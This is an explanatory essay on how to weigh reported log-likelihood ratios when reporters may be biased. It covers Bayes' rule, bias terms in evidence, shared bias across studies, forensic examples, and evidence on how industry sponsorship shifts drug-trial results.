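# Can a reported log-likelihood ratio be trusted when the reporter has a stake in the outcome?

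## What is a log-likelihood ratio, and why add up other people's?

A likelihood ratio compares how well two hypotheses predicted some data. It is the probability of the data if the first hypothesis is true, divided by their probability if the second is true. Its logarithm, the log-likelihood ratio, is zero when the data favour neither hypothesis, positive when they favour the first and negative when they favour the second. Statisticians and forensic scientists use these numbers to state the strength of evidence. The logarithm is convenient because a reader can add the figures from separate studies to see how far all of them together should change an opinion.

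Few people can rerun the studies they rely on, so they take the numbers from a reporter. Here, a reporter is anyone who produces and states the evidence, such as a researcher, an expert witness, an auditor or a forecaster. Many reporters gain or lose something depending on which hypothesis people believe. To decide what to do about that, a reader first needs to know what the numbers mean when nobody has a stake in the outcome.

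### Odds, ratios and bits

Suppose somebody tosses a coin six times and gets HHHHHT. Let H₀ be the hypothesis that the coin is fair and H₁ the hypothesis that it lands heads with probability 5/6. Under H₀ this exact sequence has probability (1/2)⁶, about 1.6%. Under H₁ it has probability (5/6)⁵ × (1/6), about 6.7%. The likelihood ratio is about 4.3 in favour of the biased coin.

Bayes' rule says what to do with the 4.3. The probability that a hypothesis H is true and the data D turn up can be written in two ways, as P(D | H) × P(H) or as P(H | D) × P(D). Setting these equal for each hypothesis and dividing one equation by the other removes P(D) and leaves the odds form of the rule:

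P(H₁ | D) / P(H₀ | D) = [P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₀)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₀)]

The odds after seeing the data (the posterior odds) equal the likelihood ratio times the odds before (the prior odds). Two people can therefore accept the same likelihood ratio, here 4.3, and still disagree about how likely it is that the coin is biased. Someone who started at odds of 1 to 10 that the coin was biased moves to 4.3 to 10, a probability of about 30%, while someone who started at even odds moves to 81%.

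Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the multiplication into addition and gives the answer in bits, where one bit doubles the odds. Each head is 5/3 as probable under H₁ as under H₀, which is 0.74 bits, and each tail is 1/3 as probable, which is −1.58 bits, so five heads and a tail add up to 2.1 bits. The tosses are independent once the coin's bias is known, meaning that one toss doesn't help predict the next, so their probabilities multiply and their logarithms add. The tosses can also come from different experiments. If one laboratory finds a ratio of 4 and another, with separate data, finds a ratio of 9 for the same two hypotheses, the combined ratio is 36, or 2 + 3.17 = 5.17 bits.

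A large likelihood ratio can still leave a hypothesis improbable if the prior is low enough. In *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony*, Cuellar (2025) describes a murder case, altered for privacy, in which police found a zipper pull tab in the defendant's backyard that was consistent with the victim's jacket. On Cuellar's figures, the match has a ratio of 101, or 6.7 bits, in favour of the tab having come from that jacket. But on the same figures there are about 505 million pull tabs in the state, so with no other evidence the prior is −28.9 bits. The total is about −22 bits, or odds of 1 in 5 million. Reading the 101 as the posterior odds is the prosecutor's fallacy.

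### The proposal to report likelihoods

An expert who reports only the ratio and leaves the prior to the court avoids that trouble. Yudkowsky proposes the same division of labour for science in *Likelihood functions, p-values, and the replication crisis*, the dialogue that the coin example above comes from. He argues that papers should publish their raw data and some likelihoods calculated from them, but never a posterior probability. An experimenter doesn't know what other evidence exists, or what somebody else will publish next week, and so can't say how probable the hypothesis now is. Readers would then multiply their own priors by whatever ratios they can find.

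The proposal is aimed at the p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the experimenter's if the null hypothesis is true. (The null hypothesis is usually that nothing unusual is going on, here that the coin is fair.) Multiplying p-values from different studies does not give a combined p-value, and a p-value is a poor measure of evidence. *On the relation between likelihood ratios and p-values for testing success probabilities* (Kager and Meester, 2024) works out how p-values relate to likelihood ratios for coin tossing. If the sample is not too small and the null hypothesis fixes the coin's bias, a p-value of 0.05 means that the likelihood ratio for any alternative over the null is at most 7.5, or 2.9 bits. The ratio can be much lower, even when the p-value is smaller. A million tosses with 498,172 heads give a p-value of 0.00026, yet those tosses are almost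 exactly as probable under a fair coin as under the hypothesis that every bias was equally likely.

P-values also depend on what the experimenter planned. If the plan was to toss six times, 14 of the 64 possible sequences are at least as lopsided as HHHHHT, so p = 0.22. If the plan was to toss until the first tail, p is the probability of needing six or more tosses, which is 0.03. Whether the same six tosses are "significant" therefore depends on an intention that readers can't check, and an experimenter who wants a particular answer can claim whichever plan gives it.

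The likelihood ratio is 4.3 under either plan. A fair coin produces HHHHHT with probability 1/64 whichever plan the experimenter followed. More generally, if the decision to stop depends only on the tosses so far, the chance of stopping at that point is the same under both hypotheses, so it cancels in the ratio.

An experimenter could keep tossing, watch the ratio, and stop when it looks good, but this seldom produces strong false evidence. Suppose the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the ratio by 5/3 and each tail by 1/3, and the average of 5/3 and 1/3 is 1. The ratio therefore behaves like a gambler's stake of 1 in a fair game. It may climb, but no rule for stopping raises its average above 1. If it reached some level k with probability greater than 1/k, a gambler who stopped at k would average more than 1, which is impossible. So under the null hypothesis, the probability of *ever* seeing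 a ratio of k or more is at most 1/k. In bits, the probability of ever seeing b or more bits of false evidence is at most 2⁻ᵇ, which for ten bits is less than one in a thousand.

In *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) derive the bound from Ville's inequality and check it by simulation. They ran 10,000 simulations of a fair coin, tested it against a coin with 65% heads, and stopped each run when the ratio reached 20 or after 500 tosses. The ratio reached 20 in 4.2% of runs, compared with the bound of 5%. Yudkowsky reports 1.4% for a similar program with a 55% coin and 300 tosses. *Likelihood Based Study Designs for Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2017) applies the same bound to studies that follow subjects until some event occurs, with the data checked after every observation.

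The best argument for adding up other people's log-likelihood ratios is that the bound also covers their running total. Ten laboratories that test the same two hypotheses on separate data, each stopping whenever it chooses, amount to one long experiment.

However, the rival hypothesis must be fixed before the data come in. When Polson and colleagues instead used whichever bias best fitted the tosses so far, the false alarm rate rose from 4.2% to 22.5%. Yudkowsky's dialogue gives an extreme example. After any twenty tosses, the hypothesis that the coin was rigged to produce exactly that sequence beats the fair coin by about a million to one, or 20 bits. Yudkowsky answers that such a contrived hypothesis deserves a prior at least 20 bits lower. That is correct, but it relies on the reader to notice that the hypothesis is contrived.

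### What the sum takes for granted

The dialogue claims that nobody can mislead with likelihoods except by lying about the data or leaving some out, but those are large exceptions. Dropping the single tail from HHHHHT raises the log-likelihood ratio from 2.1 bits to 3.7, even though every reported toss happened. A reader who adds up reported figures assumes that the data are complete, the model behind each probability is sound, the studies are independent, and the reporters honestly state what they calculated.

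Evidence is independent less often than the coin example suggests. If two papers analyse the same data set, its bits should be counted only once. Cuellar recalls the trial of Sally Clark, a British mother accused of murdering her two infants. An expert witness took the chance of one unexplained cot death as 1 in 8,500 and squared it to get about 1 in 73 million for two. Squaring assumes that the deaths were independent. If something in a family makes a second death more likely after a first, the figure is far too extreme.

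Most of a log-likelihood ratio can come from how the models are specified. *Report likelihood ratios*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared linear with exponential growth in American productivity since 1954 and found a ratio of about 50, or 5.6 bits, in favor of linear growth. But the growth rate had also become steadier over the period, which the linear model happened to capture. Once both models could allow for that, the ratio fell to 1.56, or 0.6 bits. Both figures are honest calculations from the same data, and an author who preferred the linear model could have stopped at the first.

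Forensic science has argued over this for longer than most fields because its experts report ratios and courts act on them. In *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, Lund and Iyer (2017) examined a textbook problem about broken glass. The evidence is ten measurements of refractive index (how strongly glass bends light) from a window and five from fragments found on a suspect. The analyst has to work out how surprising a match would be if the fragments came from elsewhere. That depends on how the index varies among windows, which the analyst estimates by smoothing measurements from 2,269 samples of glass. Three degrees of smoothing gave ratios of 196, 184 and 72, and the range widened when Lund and Iyer allowed other distributions that also fitted the data. They want experts to publish that range with the assumptions that produce each part of it.

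Their deeper complaint is that the ratio in Bayes' rule should be the juror's own, because the rule describes one person's beliefs. Using the expert's ratio instead has, they write, "no basis in Bayesian decision theory". Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues (2018) replied under the same title, *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, with an argument from the statistician I. J. Good. Suppose the evidence has probability x under one hypothesis and y under the other. Adding an irrelevant fact with probability θ changes these probabilities to θx and θy, but it should not change the value of the evidence. Only functions of x/y stay the same for every θ, so the likelihood ratio is the only admissible measure.

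The algebra correctly shows what form the value of evidence must take for someone who already has an x and a y, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because it doesn't show that a juror should adopt the expert's x and y. Supporters of the ratio often concede this. *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation*, a guide to the branch of forensics with the best data, calls a likelihood ratio personal because the probabilities in it are personal.

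A juror can instead treat the expert's statement as the evidence, as Lund and Iyer (2024) do in *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations*. Their imaginary juror, Alice, asks how probable it is that Bert, a fingerprint examiner, would say "identification" if the prints came from the same finger, and if they did not. Knowing only that Bert has some skill, Alice arrives at a ratio of 4. Bert then produces results from a study in which researchers knew the true answers. Examiners had declared an identification for 61.4% of the pairs from the same finger and 0.147% of the pairs from different fingers. Alice's ratio rises to 358. In another version, Bert states a ratio of a billion without any test results, and Alice gives his statement a ratio of about 2. That figure depends a good deal on the prior, which Lund and Iyer chose for ease of calculation, but Bert's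 statement alone still gives Alice no reason to add the 30 bits that a ratio of a billion represents.

There is evidence that the stated strength of a finding can differ from its measured strength. Some forensic scales use "strong support" for ratios between 1,000 and 10,000. Aggadi, Moreton and Busey (2026), in *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*, estimated ratios from trained facial examiners' answers on test pairs. In one set of twenty pairs, the highest ratio was about 27, or 4.7 bits, whereas "strong support" implies about 10 bits or more. The test designers had used difficulty rankings to select the pairs, so easier casework might yield higher ratios. Nothing in the study suggests that the examiners wanted a particular answer.

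### Stakes

The fingerprint study also gives two quantities used throughout the subject. The false positive rate, α, is the chance that an honest study reports a favourable result when the hypothesis is false. Power is the same chance when the hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis is "same finger" and the favourable result is "identification", α is 0.147% and power is 61.4%. Power divided by α is the likelihood ratio from knowing only that a favourable report arrived, here about 418, or 8.7 bits. Alice's figure is lower, at 358, because the study, though large, is finite.

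Those examiners were judging test prints, and nobody's case depended on the answer. A stake is anything the reporter gains or loses according to which hypothesis is believed or turns out to be true. It may be money, a career built on a theory, or a political cause. A reporter has a conflict of interest when a stake could make their report less accurate, whether or not it does. Journals usually ask about a narrower set of interests. Aitken and colleagues declared, in the standard wording, that they had no commercial or financial relationships that anyone could take for a conflict. Two of them had written the textbook whose glass example Lund and Iyer reworked, which the form doesn't ask about. That hardly matters in their case, because any reader can check Good's algebra. It matters much more when the report is a number based on data and choices the reader cannot see.

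People with money riding on what they report don't profit from exaggerating if they are paid for accuracy rather than for a particular outcome. An expert witness who earns a bonus if the client wins does best by giving the most persuasive number, whatever they privately believe. A forecaster can instead be paid by a proper scoring rule, under which the payment is highest on average when the forecaster states their real belief. One such rule charges the forecaster the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever then happens. A forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely expects to lose 0.72 bits by saying so and 1.34 bits by saying 99%, because the penalty is much larger if the event doesn't happen.

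## What is a favourable report worth if it might have been made anyway?

Alice, the imaginary juror, was estimating the effective likelihood ratio of Bert's report when she counted his stated ratio of a billion as 2. The effective ratio is the probability that the reporter would make the report if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability that they would make it if the hypothesis is false. A stake in a favourable answer can push this ratio far below the one the reporter states.

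### The bias term

*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) gives a simple way to calculate what a favourable report is worth. The bias probability, u, is the chance that a result is reported as favourable when an honest report would have been unfavourable. Researchers can do this by dropping certain patients, trying subgroups after the fact, changing the definition of the disease or reporting selectively. Flukes in an honest study don't count towards u, because the false positive rate α already covers them. Ioannidis expected conflicts of interest to raise u, and he counted loyalty to a theory and the need for promotion as conflicts, as well as money.

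Suppose the hypothesis is true. An honest study then gives a favourable result with probability equal to its power. The other results would honestly be unfavourable, but a fraction u of them become favourable reports, which adds u(1 − power). If the hypothesis is false, the same reasoning gives α + u(1 − α). Therefore:

effective likelihood ratio = [power + u(1 − power)] / [α + u(1 − α)]

For a study with α = 0.05 and power 0.8, a favourable report has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.05 = 16, or 4 bits, if the bias u is zero. If u is 0.1, the ratio is 0.82/0.145, about 5.7, or 2.5 bits. If u is 0.3, it is 0.86/0.335, about 2.6, or 1.4 bits. The ratio falls because bias mainly raises the denominator. A bias of 0.1 hardly changes how often true hypotheses get favourable reports, but it almost triples how often false ones do. Goodman and Greenland worked out these ratios in *Assessing the unreliability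 of the medical literature* (2007), a critique of Ioannidis, who had assigned u = 0.1 to good randomised trials with little bias.

An unfavourable report is as informative as one from a reporter with no stake. The reporter leaves an unfavourable result unchanged with probability 1 − u whether the hypothesis is true or false, so that factor cancels and leaves (1 − power)/(1 − α), which is 0.21 here, or −2.2 bits. At u = 0.3, one unfavourable report outweighs one favourable report from the same kind of source. This assumes that the stake biases the reporter only towards favourable reports. Ioannidis mentions that some conflicts of interest lead people to bury significant findings, though he thinks this is less common.

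Better studies can't fully make up for bias. The numerator of the formula is a probability, so it is at most 1. The denominator equals u + α(1 − u), so it is at least u. The effective likelihood ratio of a favourable report is therefore at most 1/u. A perfect study, with no false positives and 100% power, reaches this limit. With u = 0.1, the limit is 10, or 3.3 bits, and a study with no false positives but 80% power gives a ratio of 8.2.

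In a reply to Goodman and Greenland, Ioannidis (2007) pointed out that a favourable report therefore can't make a hypothesis more likely true than false unless u is smaller than the prior odds. One of his original examples was a search through 100,000 gene variants for about ten that affect the risk of schizophrenia. The prior odds for any one variant are about 1 in 10,000, so u would have to be lower than that before a single favourable report could make it more likely than not that the variant affects the risk.

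### Very strong evidence from fallible sources

The gap between the stated ratio and the effective one is largest when the stated ratio is very large. Suppose a laboratory reports that a suspect's DNA profile matches a stain, and that one unrelated person in a billion would match by coincidence. If the laboratory never misses a true match, the stated ratio is a billion, or 30 bits. But if switched samples or misread results lead it to wrongly report a match in one out of 10,000 comparisons between different profiles, u is 0.0001 and the effective ratio is just under 10,000, or 13.3 bits. A test with a coincidence rate of one in a million would have given an effective ratio of 9,901, so making coincidental matches a thousand times rarer barely raises the effective ratio unless the laboratory also makes fewer mistakes.

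This matters most when there is little other evidence. If the police found the suspect by searching a database, the prior odds might be 1 to 1,000. The stated ratio would raise them to a million to 1, but the effective ratio would raise them only to 10 to 1. If the error rate were one in 1,000 comparisons, the odds would be even.

Such errors have put people in prison. A jury in Tulsa, Oklahoma, convicted Timothy Durham of rape in 1993, although eleven witnesses placed him in another state. The laboratory had failed to separate the victim's DNA completely from the attacker's, and the mixture looked like Durham's profile. Later tests excluded him. The calculation applies even when the reporter has no stake, because u covers both honest mistakes and deliberate lies. A stake matters because it can make u larger and push the errors in one direction.

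The physicist Jaynes applied the same reasoning to telepathy in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of a probability textbook. Gloria Stewart reportedly guessed 9,410 of 37,100 cards correctly, with a one in five chance of getting each card right by luck. Luck alone would give about 7,420 correct guesses, give or take 77. *miracles and why not to believe them*, a post on LessWrong, puts the probability of getting exactly her score by luck at about 3 × 10⁻¹³⁹. The data favour a 25.4% chance of guessing each card correctly over a 20% chance by about 450 bits.

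Jaynes still did not believe it. The calculation compares telepathy only with luck, but such a report could come about in other ways. The experimenters might have made mistakes in their records or left out Stewart's bad days. Stewart might have used a small mirror, or somebody might have invented the data. Jaynes calls all of these "deception", whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Deception could produce the reported score about as easily as telepathy could, so the score does not help a reader choose between the two.

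Jaynes put the prior probability of telepathy at 10⁻¹⁰. Suppose a reader gives deception a prior of one in a million, which is generous to the experimenters. The effective likelihood ratio for telepathy is then about a million, or 20 bits, and the other 430 bits make no difference. Telepathy ends up with a probability of about 1 in 10,000, and nearly all the rest goes to deception. More card guesses would not have changed this. Jaynes concludes that advocates of telepathy have to make the reader think deception is less probable than telepathy. Ioannidis reached the same condition for gene variants.

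This reasoning can lead to the wrong answer. Jaynes recalls that when the mathematician Laplace was young, educated people dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky. They changed their minds after a fall in 1803 left fragments that French scientists could study. The earlier witnesses had told the truth, but the people who doubted them may still have reasoned correctly from what they knew.

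A report of something improbable can still be credible. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, gives the example of a fair lottery, where the winning number is improbable only because it is so specific. Suppose there are a million tickets and a witness names the wrong winner one time in a hundred. If the mistakes are spread evenly over all the numbers, the chance of wrongly naming ticket 48,213 is about one in a hundred million, and a report that it won is about 99% likely to be true. Now suppose the witness owns ticket 48,213 and names it in every false report, while being wrong no more often than before. The likelihood ratio falls from about a hundred million to about 100, and the report is almost certainly false.

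### Ten favourable reports

Suppose ten studies, each with α = 0.05 and power 0.8, all report favourable results. Adding their stated log-likelihood ratios gives 40 bits, or odds of about a trillion to one. If each reporter has a separate bias of u = 0.1, each report is worth 2.5 bits and the total falls to 25 bits, which is still overwhelming evidence for most purposes.

A shared bias weakens the evidence far more. For example, one sponsor might have designed all ten trials around the same flawed comparison. Suppose the probability is 0.1 that such a bias makes every report favourable, and 0.9 that all ten are honest. If the hypothesis is true, the probability of ten favourable reports is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.197. If it is false, the probability is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05¹⁰, which is almost exactly 0.1. The likelihood ratio for all ten reports together is therefore about 2, or one bit.

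| Favourable reports, with none unfavourable | Bits at face value | Bits with separate biases | Bits with one shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 12 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 20 | 12.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 40 | 25.0 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 80 | 50.0 | 0.1 |

If the reports might share a bias, the third favourable one already lowers the total. Honest studies with 80% power miss a true effect one time in five, so ten of them would all succeed only 11% of the time even if the hypothesis were true. A reader who began with even odds on the hypothesis and a 10% suspicion of shared bias should be about 67% sure of the bias after all ten succeed. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses the same effect in archaeology, legal evidence and the testing of prime numbers for cryptography, and finds that even a chance of systemic failure can make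 confidence fall as the evidence seems to get stronger.

Some disagreement among the reports would make them stronger evidence. If eight of the ten were favourable and two were not, the reader could rule out a bias that makes all ten favourable. The eight would contribute 32 bits and the two would take away 4.5, leaving 27.5. But a sponsor who understood this could arrange for two unfavourable reports. If the biased process imitates the results that a true hypothesis would produce, mixed results provide a likelihood ratio of at most 10, which is 1 divided by the probability of the shared bias.

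Philosophers had worked out much of this for scientific instruments and witnesses. *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, by Bovens and Hartmann, models a source as either fully reliable, with probability r, or a randomizer that gives a positive report with probability a whether or not the hypothesis is true. The reader doesn't know which, so each report changes the reader's opinion of the source as well as of the hypothesis.

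In their model, a reliable source correctly reports whether a testable consequence of the hypothesis holds. If that consequence has probability equal to the power when the hypothesis is true, and α when it is false, then setting a to 1 and r to 1 − u gives Ioannidis's formula. Setting a to 1 means that an unreliable source always gives a positive report, as a reporter with a strong stake would.

Bovens and Hartmann found that a second positive report from the same source, about a different consequence of the hypothesis, can lower confidence in the hypothesis. This happens when the source was already doubtful, would probably report positively anyway, and is testing consequences that aren't very likely even if the hypothesis is true. In the example above, raising the probability of shared bias from 0.1 to 0.3 is enough to make the second report lower the total.

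They also compared two positive reports on a single consequence from one source with two from independent sources. One source can be better, because if an unreliable source would seldom give a positive report, two in a row are good evidence that the source is reliable. Independent sources are better whenever (1 − a)(1 − r) is less than one half. For reporters who would say yes regardless, a is close to 1, so the condition holds and a reader should prefer independent reporters.

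Replication therefore helps most when the people who repeat a study don't share the original team's bias. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) shows that replication raises the probability that a finding is true. It cites a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases, in which only six of the 166 links studied three or more times replicated consistently. The failures to replicate are useful partly because they show that researchers in the field could obtain and publish unfavourable results.

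### Where does u come from?

Goodman and Greenland agreed with Ioannidis on the algebra, and he wrote that "our methods and results are practically identical". They disagreed about whether one number can describe bias, and about who knows its value.

Goodman and Greenland object that u lumps together practices that do different kinds of harm. They imagine a trial of a heart drug that finds no clear effect on deaths (p = 0.20) but a strong effect on heart function (p = 0.001). The investigators could emphasise heart function, leave deaths out of the paper, or manipulate the data on deaths until p = 0.01. Only the manipulation creates false evidence that the drug saves lives. In the other two cases, the evidence about heart function is unchanged. This seems right for a reader interested in one particular outcome. For a reader who asks only whether the drug does anything, each extra outcome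 is another chance of a false positive, and u should include that chance.

They also complain that the model treats p = 0.04 and p = 0.0001 alike. For a study with 80% power, they calculate a ratio of 2.7 for a p-value of exactly 0.05 and 99 for exactly 0.001. A reader can account for this by asking how often bias would produce a result that strong. On their figures, an honest report of p ≤ 0.001 has a ratio of 274. If a biased reporter could reach 0.001 as easily as 0.05, with u = 0.1 for both, the effective ratio would be only 3.4. If favourable choices in the analysis produced p ≤ 0.001 just 1% of the time, it would be about 26. Strong results deserve extra credit when they are harder to fake, but a reporter who invents data can produce a result of any strength.

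Ioannidis assumes that u is the same whether the hypothesis is true or false, because researchers usually can't know which it is. That is doubtful when the reporter knows more than the reader. A company that privately believes its drug is useless may have more reason to interfere with a trial than one that expects an honest success. Bias may also depend on the data. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) criticises Bovens and Hartmann's model because its unreliable instrument gives totally irrelevant information. Many biased researchers exaggerate their results rather than ignore them. A near miss is easier to turn into a success than a clear failure is, and near misses are more common when there is a real effect.

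The formula can use separate values of u for true and false hypotheses. With α = 0.05, power 0.8 and u = 0.1 for a false hypothesis, raising u for a true hypothesis from 0 to 1 increases the effective ratio only from 5.5 to 6.9. So the reader mainly needs to know how often this reporter would make a favourable report if the hypothesis were false. That is hard to observe, because somebody has to know independently that the hypothesis is false. Forensic laboratories can test their examiners on samples from known sources. Medical researchers usually have to rely on comparisons between sponsored and independent studies. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) uses surveys to estimate how much readers discount conflicted papers.

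A reader who is unsure of u can use its average for a single report, but not for several reports that share the same u. Suppose ten reporters share a u that is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2. The average is 0.1, but ten favourable reports are worth about 19 bits, compared with 25 if u were known to be 0.1. The shared bias in the table is the extreme case, in which u is 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1. The average is again 0.1, but the ten reports are worth one bit. Uncertainty about a shared bias therefore weakens the evidence even when the reader has the right average.

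Reporters can sometimes reduce u by letting doubters test the claim themselves. Jaynes and a student, Bretthorst, developed a method for estimating the frequencies in a signal and found it improved resolution by orders of magnitude. Jaynes thought people would have believed a claim of a 50% improvement at once, but the true figure made the two look like charlatans. They published many worked analyses and gave away their programs so that sceptics could try the method on data of their own choosing. Other researchers eventually accepted it.

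## How far do financial stakes shift published results?

Most attempts to measure the effect of a stake begin by comparing how often industry-funded and independent studies favour the product. A gap doesn't prove bias. A company that knows its own drugs may fund trials of only the good ones, and honest trials would then favour sponsors more often than average. The company may also test its drug against a weak competitor. Even if that trial is accurate, a doctor could learn little from it about how the drug compares with a strong competitor.

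To separate bias from these choices, researchers need trials that compared the same treatments but had different funders. Such trials are rare in most of medicine, but psychiatry has a good number.

### The same drugs under different funders

Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and over the next 15 years or so paid for 14 trials comparing it with Prozac, which Eli Lilly made. Effexor did better in 12 of them. Three trials with other funding compared the same two drugs, and Effexor did better in one. All 17 trials were randomised and double-blind, so neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting which drug.

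Because three trials are too few to settle anything, *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) makes the same comparison across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. These trials had 1,215 arms, where an arm is the group of patients who get one of the treatments. An arm counts as sponsored if the company that makes or markets the drug was involved in the trial, usually by funding it or employing an author.

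For example, in placebo-controlled trials of paroxetine that involved the drug's maker, 47% of patients on paroxetine responded, compared with 31% of those on the placebo, a difference of 16 percentage points. In the other trials, 25% responded on paroxetine and 23% on the placebo, a difference of 2 points. The sponsorship effect for this pair is the gap between those differences, 14 points. Patients on the placebo also did better in the sponsored trials, which is why the method compares differences between arms and not the response to the drug alone.

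Across all the pairs, sponsorship raised a drug's reported advantage by 0.17 standard deviations, where a standard deviation is the typical spread of results among the arms. That is about half the average arm's advantage of 0.35 over the placebo, or over the least effective drug in trials without a placebo. A sponsored arm was also 10 percentage points more likely to be significantly better than the other arms, and 28 points more likely to have the best result in its trial.

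Timing seems to explain little of this effect, which fell only slightly, to 0.15, when Oostrom used only trials published after approval. Timing could matter because companies tend to test a drug early in its life, and a drug approved thanks to a lucky result will look worse in later trials, whoever pays for them. The effect fell further, to 0.10, when larger trials got more weight, so a reader who weights trials by size when pooling them faces less distortion than the headline figure suggests. Most of the evidence comes from antidepressant trials. For antipsychotics alone, the estimate is 0.09, which is compatible with no effect.

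Oostrom also found that companies fund more effective drugs and choose weaker competitors. Comparing within pairs removes both influences, so the 0.17 excludes whatever a sponsor gains by choosing a weaker competitor.

The word "unsponsored" can be misleading here. Only 11% of the trials had no sponsored arm, and in many of the others the maker of the competing drug was paying. Among drug pairs with at least one trial free of company money, the sponsorship effect was 0.16, relative to an average advantage of 0.41. Among pairs that only companies had tested, it was 0.25, relative to an average of 0.30. The larger effect is what one would expect if each company tilts results toward its own drug, because the gap between two rivals' trials then includes both tilts.

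### Hidden trials or slanted ones?

A sponsor could gain this advantage by designing a trial that suits its drug, or by deciding what to publish after seeing the results. In the psychiatric data, the advantage seems to come mainly from decisions about what to publish. A result one standard deviation better raised the chance of publication by about 15 percentage points among sponsored arms, but made no clear difference among the others.

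The data also include 77 unpublished trials, which earlier reviewers had found by searching registries and asking regulators and companies. Adding them reduced the sponsorship effect by 20%. There are probably many more, because Oostrom had results for only 23%, or about one in four, of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. If each known unpublished trial represents four like it, the effect falls by about half. If every trial in the sample represents four, and the missing ones resemble the known unpublished ones, it falls by about 90%. The share of the effect that publication explains therefore depends heavily on what the missing trials found.

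There is little sign that sponsors slanted the trials themselves. Sponsored and unsponsored trials of the same pair of drugs had similar doses, lengths and numbers of patients, and their patients were about equally ill at the start. Oostrom used such features to predict how well each drug would do, and the predictions account for only 4% of the sponsorship effect. But the confidence interval runs from −38% to 45%, so design could still explain a good deal of the effect. The data also don't cover how closely staff monitored patients or how willing patients were to keep taking the drug.

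If hidden trials are the main cause of the sponsorship effect, the effect should shrink when hiding trials becomes harder. From July 2005, a group of leading medical journals refused to publish new trials unless the researchers had registered them before enrolling patients. The sponsorship effect was 0.22 among trials published up to 2005 and about 0.07 among later ones. It was close to zero among registered trials, but these make up only 12% of the sample and the estimate is imprecise.

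Published results became less lopsided after 2005, but these data don't show how much of that change was due to registration. A 2007 US law required many trials to report their results, and attitudes to secrecy were changing in the same years. Registration also didn't stop companies from leaving trials unreported, since results were missing for most of the 163 registered trials.

### Industry against everyone else

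The older and much larger literature compares industry-funded studies with all others. Lexchin and colleagues reviewed it for drug research in 2003 and concluded that sponsored studies were more likely to favour the sponsor's product. *The effectiveness of extra corporeal shock wave therapy for plantar heel pain* cites that conclusion and describes a small case of the same problem. At least two of the trials it analysed had support from a manufacturer of the equipment, and both reported a significant benefit. The published papers did not make that support explicit. In a third trial, the investigators declared that a company had supplied their equipment, and they found no significant effect.

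The standard figures come from Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), which combines 75 papers on drugs and medical devices. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers compare more than 8,000 trials. Industry-funded studies reported favourable results 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). Their conclusions also agreed with their results less often, so a sponsored paper's results are a better guide than its conclusions. A current guideline for trial protocols, *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, still relies on the 1.34 figure.

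Cochrane also checked whether sponsored studies used worse methods. Sponsored studies did better on blinding and no differently on most of the other usual criteria, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments. The reviewers infer a bias that standard checklists don't detect. That fits the psychiatric evidence, because checking the quality of a published trial doesn't reveal a missing one. But the results would look the same if companies funded better drugs, and the review can't rule that out.

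Grouping trials as "industry-funded" can hide bias as well as exaggerate it. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* (Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues, 2007) examined 192 trials that compared a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, with another statin or a different medicine. Industry-funded trials as a group did not differ significantly from the rest. But among the 95 industry-funded trials, the odds of a favourable result were 20 times as high when the maker of the drug under test had paid as when another company had, and the odds of a favourable conclusion were 35 times as high. The confidence intervals are very wide (4 to 93 for results, 7 to 168 for conclusions), so the exact figures mean little, but the direction is clear. Opposing biases from rival sponsors would explain why industry-funded trials looked neutral as a group.

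Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues (2023), in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, examined the 600 most cited trials of that period. Of the 409 with any industry funding, 364 (89%) reached a conclusion that favoured the sponsor's treatment. The share was 92% when industry was the only funder and 80% when it was one of several funders, an odds ratio of 2.9. These figures have no independent comparison group, because a trial without a sponsor can't favour one. Doctors may also cite successful treatments more than failed ones, which would raise the 89% even if no one misreported results.

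### Where the effect is missing or reversed

*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* (Krauth, Anglemyer and colleagues, 2014) combined 49 animal experiments on hardening of the arteries. Statins reduced the disease by 1.99 standard deviations in studies without industry support and by 0.73 in studies with some.

Krauth and colleagues suggest that companies have different interests during animal testing. A firm that exaggerates a drug's effect in rabbits may waste a fortune testing it in people, so it gains from caution until the human trials begin. Academic scientists, meanwhile, find striking results easier to publish. This explanation is plausible, but the sample is thin, since industry was the sole funder of only three of the 63 studies in the review. The written conclusions also followed the more familiar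 pattern, favouring the statin more often when industry contributed money (18 of 19 studies) than when all the funding came from elsewhere (21 of 28).

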